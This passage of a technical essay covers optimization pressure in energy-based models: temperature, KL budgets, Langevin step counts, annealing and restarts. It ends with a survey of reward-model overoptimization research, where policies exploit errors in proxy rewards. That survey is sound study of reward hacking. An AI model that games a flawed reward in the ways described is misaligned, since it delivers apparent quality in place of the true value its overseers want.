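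Freezing also shows up in the growth formula. The specific heat is the variance of the energy divided by T², and Derrida found that in the limit of a large system, the specific heat per particle drops to zero below the critical temperature. When the variance vanishes, the KL divergence stops growing.

In real problems, similar answers have similar energies, so the assumption of independence fails. Derrida calls the independent-energy model a crude approximation to more realistic models, though for one class of spin glasses it gave the lowest energy to within 10%. A language model that produces many rewordings of one excellent answer might freeze onto the whole group, and its outputs could still look varied.

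At the same temperature, a sampler can stay near the minimum of the random energy model but well above the minimum of the quadratic energy. In *Exponential mixing time for the Davies dynamics of the quantum random energy model* (2026), the random energy model has 2ⁿ configurations whose energies have variance n, and it freezes at T = 0.85 for any n. With n = 1,000, a sampler at T = 0.8 therefore stays near the minimum of about −1,180. At the same temperature, a sampler on the quadratic energy in 1,000 dimensions stays about 400 above the minimum.

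### Models fitted to too little data

Besides increasing selection, Fields and colleagues show that lowering the temperature can correct an error made in training the energy function. They started from the low-temperature sampling used in protein design. Designers fit an energy function to natural sequences from a family of related proteins, and the sampling temperature often determines whether a new sequence is a working enzyme.

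To explain this, Fields and colleagues use a model with two energy levels. A few good states have energy 0, and many bad states have energy Δ, called the gap. The true probability of a state is proportional to 1 if it is good and exp(−Δ) if it is bad. A learner uses a limited number of samples to classify states as good or bad and to estimate the gap by maximum likelihood. Fields and colleagues then sample the fitted model at different temperatures, where T = 1 leaves it unchanged. They score the results by the KL divergence from the samples to the true distribution, which penalizes both bad outputs and a lack of variety.

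One run has three good states, seven bad ones and a gap of 5. Its ten samples happen to include only two of the good states and none of the bad ones, so the learner marks the third good state as bad. With no samples from the states marked bad, the estimated gap would be infinite, so the fitting procedure assumes that those states have a total probability of 1 in 11. The fitted gap is then log 40, or 3.7, which is below the true gap of 5.

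| | Truth | Fitted model, T = 1 | Fitted model, T = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bad states, total | 1.5% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Missed good state | 32.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The fitted model produces bad states five times as often as it should. The formula for the best temperature gives 0.84 here, which roughly halves the error. Cooling to this temperature moves the samples away from the fitted model and slightly closer to the true distribution. It also makes the missed good state even rarer, because temperature changes the size of the energy gap but not which states the model assigns low energy.

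The formula means that, at the best temperature, the fitted gap divided by T equals the true difference in average energy between the states the model marks bad and those it marks good. In the run above, that difference is 7/8 of 5, or about 4.4, because one of the eight states marked bad is actually good.

The same rule sometimes raises the temperature. Suppose there are five good states and ten bad ones, with an energy gap of only 2, so bad states are fairly common. Ten samples cover four good states and two bad ones, and the learner marks all six as good. If the fitting procedure again assumes a total probability of 1 in 11 for the rest, the fitted gap is 2.7. The true difference in average energy between the marked states and the rest is only 1.1, because each group contains mistakes. The best temperature is then 2.4. The fitted gap is too large for such a poor ranking, and a higher temperature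 reduces the ranking's effect on sampling.

Fields and colleagues ran larger experiments with 20 good states and 80 bad ones, averaging 50 runs for each combination of gap and sample size. With few samples, cooling helped when the gap was large and warming helped when it was small. With many samples, the fitted temperature needed no change.

A repeat of the test used a four-by-four Ising model, a grid of 16 magnetic spins in which neighbours tend to point the same way. The grid has only 65,536 configurations, so a program can compute every probability exactly. The learner had no information about which spins interacted, so it had to estimate a coupling for every pair. When trained on 54 samples from a system at a true temperature of 2.3, it did better when cooled, but with the same number of samples from a system at a true temperature of 4, it did better when warmed.

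In the first of those settings, the fitted model gave too little probability to configurations just above the minimum and too much to those far above it. Each high-energy configuration was still unlikely, but there were so many that together they caused most of the error. The general test compares the true energies, measured in units of the true temperature, with the fitted energies across the model's samples. Cooling improves the samples if the true energy rises by more than one unit for each unit of fitted energy, and warming improves them if it rises by less.

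The answer also depends on the score. Fields and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in the other direction, which mainly penalizes failing to produce good states. By that score, the best temperature was always 1 or higher, so cooling never helped. A protein designer who can discard failures in the laboratory might accept more of them to get more variety, but someone deploying an agent without checks would not.

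These experiments are convincing evidence that temperature can repair a badly scaled energy function. They are less direct evidence about proteins, because Fields and colleagues worked only with systems whose true distribution they knew. Nobody knows the true distribution for an actual protein family, so designers have to find a good temperature by testing sequences. A temperature of 0.8 may therefore select hard for low energy in one model and correct a badly scaled energy function in another, and it's impossible to tell which from the temperature alone.

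### Choosing a budget and solving for the temperature

Designers can avoid most problems with units by first choosing the pressure, as a KL budget, and then finding the temperature that produces that divergence. The KL divergence never falls as the sampler cools, so a program can find the temperature by bisection, cooling if the divergence is below the budget and warming if it is above. In the three-outcome example, a budget of 0.5 nats gives T = 0.78. Multiplying the energies by ten raises this temperature to 7.8 and leaves the outputs unchanged.

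*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same idea to train agents against unfavourable conditions. It starts with several models of the environment and gives more weight to those in which the agent does badly, up to a KL divergence budget. The weights follow a Boltzmann formula, and a search over 1/T finds the value at which the divergence equals the budget. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a target for entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are. It raises the temperature when entropy is below the target and lowers it when entropy is above.

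A cap on the probability ratio works too if the energies have a known minimum. In the three-outcome example, a cap of 2 gives T = 1.165. The lowest-energy output has the largest ratio, and a sample from the reference distribution may not contain that output, so the calculation needs E_min. If the energies have no lower limit, the designers must clip them first.

A KL budget doesn't require the minimum, but designers must estimate the divergence from samples. Phan and colleagues study an estimate that avoids the unknown constant Z. A program draws n outputs from p₀, gives each a weight λ proportional to exp(−E/T), and scales the weights to add up to 1. The estimate is

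KL ≈ Σ λ log(nλ)

The estimate is zero when the weights are equal and log n when one output has all the weight. Phan and colleagues prove that, on average, it exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2 (0.69 nats).

The estimate can fall short by much more, because with 1,000 samples it can't exceed 6.9 nats, whatever the true value. Phan and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that reliable estimates take roughly exp(KL) samples, or about 3,000 for a divergence of 8 nats and nearly 500 million for 20. A designer with too few samples would see an estimate within the budget and might lower the temperature further.

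The danger is smaller when the system chooses its output using the same number of draws and the same weights as the estimate. Phan and colleagues prove that the divergence of such a system is at most the average of the estimate over many batches. In the cases they tried, averaging 16 batches was enough for a dependable upper limit. The guarantee covers a program that stops at n draws, but not training a model towards the full Boltzmann distribution or a sampler that hasn't converged to it.

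The budget also has to apply to each input separately, because the same temperature produces a different divergence when good answers are common than when they are rare. An average over many inputs could hide a few on which selection is extreme.

Dong and colleagues tested a KL divergence budget on simulated robots. They started with a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour and improved it using a critic, a network that predicts how well an action will turn out. The energy is the negative of the critic's score. After each training step, their method estimates the updated policy's KL divergence from the original. It raises a multiplier that acts like a temperature if the estimate is over the budget, and lowers the multiplier if the estimate is under.

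Across 50 tasks, this approach succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 35% with a fixed multiplier and 46% for the best other method. On a separate robot-arm task, success with the fixed multiplier fell from over 80% to nearly zero during training, while the version with a budget remained stable. Adding a KL penalty to the training loss worked less well, because a strong signal from the critic pushed the divergence past its limit.

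The size of the budget still mattered. When Dong and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 4, small budgets did best on most groups of tasks, but performance on one group of puzzles improved steadily as the budget grew. They could compare budgets because the simulator showed whether each attempt had succeeded. Designers who can measure success only by energy can hold the pressure at a chosen level, but they have no such test to help them choose that level.

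## Does the number of inference steps measure optimization pressure?

For one sampler with a fixed temperature, step size and starting distribution, more steps bring the outputs closer to the Boltzmann distribution, which usually lowers their energy. Step counts are hard to compare between systems because the effect of a step depends on the step size, the slope of the energy and how the model learned the energy. Extra steps may not help a run stuck in a poor local minimum, and with some models they make the output worse.

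### A case with an exact answer

Take the energy E(x) = x²/2 and let candidates start from a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1. Each Langevin step of size a moves a candidate by −ax and adds noise with variance 2aT. Let t be the number of steps times the step size, so 30 steps of size 0.1 give t = 3. When the steps are small, the mean shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. The variance v changes at the rate −2v + 2T, because the pull towards zero squeezes the candidates together while the noise spreads them out. Solving both equations gives

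mean = 5e^(−t)

variance = T + (1 − T)e^(−2t)

| Time t | Temperature | Mean | Variance | Average energy | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either | 5 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.84 | 0.135 | 1.76 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.222 | 1.80 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.08 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Infinite |
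| No limit | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 13.2 |

Taking more steps moves the average of the candidates closer to the minimum, while the temperature sets how widely they remain spread. The energy at t = 1 is almost the same for T = 0 and T = 0.1, so in a short run it depends almost entirely on the number of steps. Temperature matters more in a long run. At T = 0.1 the KL divergence from the starting distribution levels off at 13.2 nats, but at T = 0 it keeps growing because the candidates keep concentrating around the minimum. In this example a designer can limit optimization pressure through either the number of steps or the temperature.

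The effect of a given number of steps depends on the units of energy, as the effect of a given temperature does. If the energy is sx²/2, where s is the curvature, the mean of x shrinks as e^(−st) over time t. Multiplying every energy by ten makes the mean shrink ten times as fast, so three steps have the same effect as 30 did before.

### Stopping early as a penalty for leaving the start

Without noise, a candidate that starts at x₀ reaches x₀e^(−st) at time t. Compare this with a system that finds an exact minimum but pays a penalty for moving away from x₀:

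minimize sx²/2 + (λ/2)(x − x₀)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = λx₀/(s + λ). The two answers agree when

λ = s/(e^(st) − 1)

Stopping at time t gives the same result as running to the end with a penalty of strength λ. With s = 1, λ is 0.58 at t = 1 and 0.05 at t = 3.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved this equivalence for least-squares regression, where the candidate is a set of coefficients and the energy is the squared error on the data. It also holds exactly for a finite number of gradient descent steps if the step size is small enough. They also compared early stopping with ridge regression, which penalizes all directions equally. With the ridge penalty set to 1/t, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. When each method uses its own best setting, the average error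 of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. Early stopping is therefore a reasonable substitute for an explicit penalty, at least when the energy is quadratic.

Early stopping has a weakness as a safeguard against a flawed energy, because the penalty λ in the formula is strongest in directions where the energy is nearly flat and weakest where it is steep. At t = 3, λ is 0.33 for a curvature of 0.01 but only 0.0000015 for a curvature of 5. If an error in the energy creates a steep slope towards a bad output, descent follows that slope early, and stopping at t = 3 does almost nothing to prevent it.

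Staying near the starting point is also useful only if the starting point is good. An agent that started with a person's plan and improved it for a few steps would keep much of that plan. But Energy-Based Reasoners and Energy-Based Transformers both start from random noise, so stopping them early gives an unfinished answer. The penalty also depends on distance from x₀ rather than on probability, so an output close to x₀ may still be one that the reference distribution almost never produces.

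### What falls during a Langevin run

At a positive temperature, single candidates often move uphill. The quantity that always falls is the free energy of the whole distribution ρ of candidates:

F(ρ) = average energy + T × ∫ρ log ρ

The integral is the negative entropy, so both greater spread and lower energy reduce the free energy. The free energy is the objective from the case for sampling, with a flat reference distribution, so lowering it also lowers the KL divergence to the Boltzmann distribution p_T.

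Mathematicians already knew that this quantity can't rise during a run when Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1999), in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation*, showed that Langevin dynamics follows its steepest descent. Steepness needs a measure of distance between distributions, and theirs was the Wasserstein distance d. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. They built a sequence in which each new distribution ρ minimizes

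½ d(previous, ρ)² + h F(ρ)

and proved that the sequence approaches the Langevin path as h goes to zero. Every small stretch of a Langevin run is thus a compromise between lowering the free energy and staying near the last distribution.

In the quadratic example at T = 0.1, the KL divergence to the Boltzmann distribution falls from 128 nats at the start to 17 at t = 1 and 0.3 at t = 3. The step count therefore measures progress towards p_T in a precise sense. *Learning Latent Space Energy-Based Prior Model* (2020) uses the same steady fall to justify runs of only 20 steps.

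But progress towards p_T isn't always optimization. If Langevin dynamics starts at the exact minimum of x²/2 and runs at T = 0.1, the average energy rises from 0 to 0.05. In 1,000 dimensions at T = 1, it rises from 0 to 500. Every extra step undoes some of the optimization, even though the free energy falls throughout.

### Energy barriers and annealing

Unlike the quadratic energy, which has a single valley, learned energies usually have many, and a sampler must climb the ridge between two valleys to move from one to the other. If the ridge rises B above the valley floor, a Langevin sampler at temperature T reaches the top with a frequency roughly proportional to exp(−B/T), so the average crossing time grows as exp(B/T). Chemists use the same rule, the Arrhenius law, for reaction rates.

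Suppose a run starts in a valley with energy 1, and a ridge at energy 3 separates it from a deeper valley with energy 0. The barrier is then 2 on the way to the deeper valley and 3 on the way back. In a simplified model, the sampler tries to cross once per step, and at temperature T it succeeds with probability exp(−2/T) going there and exp(−3/T) returning. The table leaves out movement within each valley.

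| Temperature | Average steps to cross | Average energy after 1,000 steps | Average energy after an unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 148 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 786 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 0.96 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

Lowering the temperature always lowers the average energy if the number of steps is unlimited, but with 1,000 steps, cooling from 0.4 to 0.2 raises it from 0.08 to 0.96 because most runs never leave the first valley. The earlier proof that cooling never reduces optimization pressure applies to true Boltzmann samples, which these runs don't produce. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) describes the same problem in models of images, where separate runs stay trapped near different minima.

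Simulated annealing is the usual remedy, because the sampler can cross barriers while it is still hot. In the example, 600 steps at T = 0.4 followed by 400 at T = 0.3 give an average energy of 0.066, lower than 1,000 steps at either temperature. The cooling has to be slow, because a sampler can cross a barrier of height B in about n steps only if its temperature is at least B/ln n. For a barrier of height 2, the minimum temperature is 0.29 with 1,000 steps and 0.14 with a million, so a thousand times as much computation only halves this minimum.

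After annealing, the final temperature describes only part of the outcome. The run above ends at T = 0.3, but it chooses between the two valleys with the odds of a Boltzmann sample at T = 0.38. If the designers cooled it quickly to 0.01, each candidate would settle at the bottom of its valley, but the odds of ending up in each valley would still be those at 0.38. Someone who saw only the setting of 0.01 would greatly overestimate how hard the system had searched for the global minimum.

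### The temperature implied by noise and step size

Many published samplers don't state a temperature. They use the update

x ← x − a∇E(x) + σξ

with the noise level σ and the step size a as separate settings. Langevin dynamics requires noise with variance 2aT, so σ² = 2aT, and the effective temperature is

T = σ²/(2a)

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) uses a step size of ε²/2 and noise with standard deviation ε, which gives a temperature of 1 for every ε. The algorithm in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) sets the noise independently of the gradient step, so its temperature need not be 1. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) uses a step size of 5 and a noise setting of 3 in training. The temperature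 is then 0.9 if 3 is a standard deviation, and 0.3 if it is a variance.

| System | Step size | Noise, standard deviation | Effective temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijkamp and colleagues | ε²/2 | ε | 1 |
| Energy-Based Transformers, training | 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Energy-Based Transformers, inference | any | 0 | 0 |
| Energy-Based Reasoners, start of a Sudoku run | 250 | 0.4 | 0.00032 |
| Energy-Based Reasoners, end of a Sudoku run | 250 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |

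These numbers don't rank the systems by optimization pressure, because each model has its own energy scale. Nijkamp and colleagues point out that even with matched noise, a sampler behaves like plain gradient descent if the gradients are very large and like a random walk if they are very small. The formula is more useful for showing the effect of changing a setting. Doubling the step size without changing the noise halves the temperature, so a change meant only to speed up the search also makes it greedier.

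The formula assumes small steps, and several of these steps are large. For the energy sx²/2, which has curvature s, step size a gives a long-run variance of T/s divided by (1 − as/2). This variance grows without limit as the step size times the curvature approaches 2. The update is therefore unstable where the curvature exceeds 0.4 for a step size of 5, or 0.008 for a step size of 250. Energy-Based Reasoners rescales the state after each step, which keeps it from diverging.

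### Models trained for a fixed number of steps

Training can adapt an energy to the number of steps the sampler will take. To train an image model, Nijkamp and colleagues run the sampler for a set number of steps, then lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of the images the sampler produced. They found that training easily adjusts the strength of the gradients until a short run from almost any starting point gives good images. The model therefore learns to produce good images at the usual number of steps, whether or not further steps would also produce them.

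Running earlier models for much longer produced oversaturated images with much lower energy than real photographs. This happened with every earlier model of this type that was examined. In one test on pictures of flowers, long runs started from real images. A model trained with 100-step runs from noise drifted away from realistic pictures. Another model kept the pictures realistic after training with 500 steps per update, where each run continued from the end of the previous one. This also required tuning the noise correctly.

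In the faulty models, the energy function assigned its lowest energies to unrealistic images, and the step limit acted as a safeguard by stopping short runs before they reached those images. *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* accepts this dependence on the step limit. It treats the fixed-length run as the model and discards the Boltzmann distribution after training. The number of steps is then part of the model's definition, so changing it gives a different model.

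### Energy-Based Transformers

Later systems tried to make extra steps useful. Chen and colleagues trace this idea through two earlier designs for reasoning problems. IREM (2022) ran gradient descent on a learned energy over candidate solutions. IRED (2024) added training methods from diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in stages, and used a sequence of energy functions that starts smooth, with few barriers, and becomes sharper. This is a form of annealing that changes the energy function and need not change the temperature. Gladstone and colleagues credit earlier work of this kind with impressive generalization, but note that it covered only small problems and used more computation mainly by adding gradient steps.

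The Energy-Based Transformer applies the method to ordinary text. To predict the next token, it starts with a random prediction, which has one number for each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. A transformer assigns an energy to the text so far combined with that prediction, and gradient descent adjusts the prediction to lower the energy. Training uses only two or three of these steps and compares the result with the actual next token.

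In the best-known result, extra computation at inference improved perplexity by up to 29% over the same model with minimal computation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. It was measured on four datasets unlike the training text, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension, elementary arithmetic questions and matching brackets. The 29% figure combines the effects of taking more steps and choosing the lowest-energy prediction from several runs. The ordinary transformer in the comparison did not improve, because it makes one fixed pass per token.

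So the 29% doesn't measure a lead over ordinary transformers in final answer quality, or the effect of steps alone. An ordinary language model can also use more computation by writing out its reasoning, but these models were too small to benefit from that. A descent step also takes more computation than an ordinary pass, about 3.3 times as much during training.

A test on the bracket dataset distinguishes between the two methods. Gladstone and colleagues removed one part of the training at a time and measured the percentage improvement in perplexity.

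| Training | More steps | More steps and selection among runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without stored earlier predictions | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| Without random step sizes | −1.47 | 0.19 |

Removing the noise raised the gain from extra steps from 7.19% to 17.2%, but cut the gain with selection from 18.7% to 17.0%, so selecting among runs no longer added anything. Gladstone and colleagues explain that noise makes training explore more of the energy function. A single descent then improves less, but selecting among separate descents helps more.

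The noise in this test is added only during training, and the paper's inference procedure has none. The test therefore shows how training noise shapes an energy that the system later minimizes, and it does not compare hot and cold inference. The full method's advantage is also small, at 1.7 points on one dataset.

The column for extra steps has a wider range, from a loss of 1.47% to a gain of 17.2%. All five models took extra steps on the same task and differed only in their training. Extra steps made the predictions worse when training always used the same step size. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of what the steps achieve, even among near-identical models.

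Step counts are even less comparable between different kinds of model. Gladstone and colleagues tested a version of their model for denoising images against a diffusion transformer. On images noisier than those in training, their model scored 23.3 decibels on a standard measure of image quality after three descent steps, while the diffusion transformer scored 19.6 after 300 denoising steps.

### More steps or more restarts

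A system with extra computation can either continue one run or start several and keep the lowest-energy result. In the two-valley example at T = 0.1, a run of 1,000 steps that starts in the shallow valley has a 0.0002% chance of leaving it. Five times as many steps raise that chance to 0.001%. If a random start lands in the deep valley 30% of the time, five separate runs have an 83% chance of finding it.

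The choice between one long run and several short ones matters less for the Energy-Based Reasoners, because their training removes most of the places where a run can get stuck. On hard Sudoku puzzles, Chen and colleagues solved 99.41% with one run of 64 iterations and 99.57% with eight runs of 8 iterations, which took about the same compute. The gap is no larger than the variation between training runs. Restarts have a clearer advantage when each run stops on convergence. Eight such runs solved 99.92% of the puzzles and took an average of about 45 iterations in total, fewer than the single run of 64.

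Stopping too soon lowers the solve rate, however. With a looser rule that ended runs after 2.1 iterations on average, single runs solved only 74%. Choosing among eight runs brought this back to 96%.

Other results from 2026 show that extra iterations eventually stop having an effect. Chen and colleagues list earlier measurements on the same Sudoku test for looped models such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which apply the same layers repeatedly without an energy function.

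| System | 8 iterations | 32 iterations | 128 iterations | 320 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | 50.0% | 64.5% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| HRM | 50.4% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 79.3% | 86.6% | 90.4% | 92.1% |

Increasing the number of iterations from 32 to 320 improves the looped transformer's score by 1.6 points and the Tiny Recursive Model's by 5.5. One reason the gains aren't larger is that a run can reach a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis that found HRM settling at fixed points with wrong answers. In some other 2026 systems, a more thorough search would make the results worse. For example, the maze solver of Hoover and colleagues assigns lower energy to an empty maze than to the correct path.

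Restarts and steps also differ in how much pressure they can apply. Keeping the best of N runs makes any result at most N times as likely as it is in a single run, by the same argument that caps best-of-N. Adding steps has no such cap. In the quadratic example at T = 0, the probability density at the minimum grows without limit as steps are added. However, the cap on restarts is relative to a single run, whose results may already be far from any safe reference distribution.

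Even a small number of restarts can be too many for a weak energy function. Gladstone and colleagues found that early in training, choosing from ten predictions sometimes gave worse results than choosing from two. They think the larger set was more likely to include a bad prediction with mistakenly low energy. With more training data, choosing from ten gave better results.

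## Does harder optimization of a flawed energy give worse results?

Harder optimization gives worse results when the best-scoring outputs get their scores mainly from errors in the energy. Experimenters have found this in language models, image generators, robot planners and translation systems. They have also found tasks where lower energy keeps giving better results, sometimes with the same model and the same search. The outcome depends in large part on how big the errors can get and whether they affect the scores of bad outputs.

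### True value plus error

Most of this research uses scores where higher is better, so the proxy score U here is the negative of the energy. Write it as

U = V + X

where V is an output's true value and X is the error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution for outputs drawn from the reference distribution. An output with U = 6 has some value V and an error of 6 − V. The likelihood of each combination is proportional to exp(−V²/2 − (6 − V)²/2), which is symmetric around V = 3, so the expected true value is 3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula for independent normal variables with mean zero:

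E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

In the example, half of the apparent gain is real, and selecting harder always helps.

This reverses with a different kind of error, where X keeps the same mean and variance but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values far more often.

| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
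|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, X exceeds 6 about once in 1,000 draws, while V exceeds 6 about once in a billion. A very high score is therefore almost always due to error, and the expected V falls back towards its reference average of zero. A designer who tested this proxy only up to a score of 3 would not see the decline, because in that range it does slightly better than the proxy with normal errors.

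For a Boltzmann sampler, a simple condition shows whether more pressure helps. With β = 1/T as before, the calculation that gave the change in average energy also gives the change in average true value:

d⟨V⟩/dβ = Cov(V, U)

where the covariance is over the outputs that the sampler currently produces. Cooling improves the true result as long as better scores go with better outputs at the current temperature. With independent normal variables, the covariance equals Var(V) at every temperature, so cooling never stops helping.

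### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty protects against errors in the proxy. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the proxy U is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(U/T) is infinite at every temperature T, so the Boltzmann distribution doesn't exist.

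They prove in their first theorem that if proxy scores are heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One way to construct them is to raise the total probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. This raises the average score by about c or more, while the KL divergence shrinks as t grows.

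Suppose a score above t has a reference probability of 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above one million to one in 100,000 adds about the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Capping the probability ratio below ten million would prevent both changes, because each makes some outputs at least ten million times as likely.

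Another theorem extends this to language models, which choose one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original model can have an enormous proxy score but a V no better than the original model's.

The results are much better for light-tailed scores, where a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the best policy's expected V grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

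Kwa and colleagues also study selecting outputs whose score passes a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, raising the threshold brings expected V back to its reference average if the error is heavy-tailed, and raises it without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of V. A quantilizer's bound on hidden harm still holds with heavy-tailed error, but very strict selection raises expected V almost no higher than its reference average.

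These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy score and the divergence will more often grow together. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed target, because the system can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme. Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure, but clipped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

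The paper tested two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normally distributed on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling 7B's scores also looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A policy that returned the highest-scoring text found in a search against Starling 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. For Starling, the exploit in the first theorem gains too little reward to justify that much divergence, though a stronger search might find higher-scoring texts.

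Light tails alone don't guarantee safety, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. Suppose quality V is standard normal, and the error X is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where X is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so expected V never rises above 1, however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why experiments with light-tailed reward models still show overoptimization.

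### Language models and their reward models

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard" and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

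best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

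Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget tuned for one method can't be reused for the other. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and the gold score on a single question can fall and then rise as N grows. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, best-of-N chose an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

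Overoptimization also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the decline and may have made it worse.

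How far to optimize depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant, and annotators compare M pairs. With a KL budget of K nats, the expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

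Increasing the budget beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to select on. If p is 1%, this budget is about 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and about 9.9 nats for a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the largest possible gain only from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score over all N up to 8,192 grew in line with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. The results for that proxy don't determine the exact formula, because log M fits them almost as well (R² = 0.990), but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M (R² = 0.571). Boltzmann weighting gave the same pattern as best-of-N.

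Best-of-N also has a theoretical worst case. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at least 0.17 × ε√N, where ε measures the reward model's error, so quadrupling N doubles the minimum shortfall.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on questions with known answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a reward model to choose one. They then tried subtracting a penalty for atypical answers from the reward model's score. To compute the penalty, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was atypical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

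| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only test whose questions the small network had trained on, but helped less on the other two tests. On those two, ignoring the reward score and choosing the most typical answer worked better than either method, with 22.1% correct on BigBench-Hard at N = 512. Using the reward model therefore reduced accuracy overall on those tests, and changing N would not have fixed this.

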